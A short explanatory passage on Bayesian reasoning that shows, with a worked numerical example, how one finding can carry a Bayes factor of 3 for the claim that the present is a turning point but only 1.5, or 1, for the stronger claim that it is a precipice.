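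The two senses shouldn't be read from the same column, because one piece of evidence can have a different Bayes factor for each. Suppose a finding, such as a rapid fall in the cost of reading documents, has a 90 percent chance of appearing at either a precipice or a mere turning point, and a 30 percent chance in an ordinary period. Its Bayes factor for the weak claim is 0.9 ÷ 0.3 = 3. For the strong claim, the alternatives to a precipice are a mere turning point and an ordinary period. If those are equally likely, the finding has a 60 percent chance of appearing without a precipice, and the factor is 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5. For somebody who already accepts that the present is a turning point, the factor is 1, so the finding is no evidence of a precipice.
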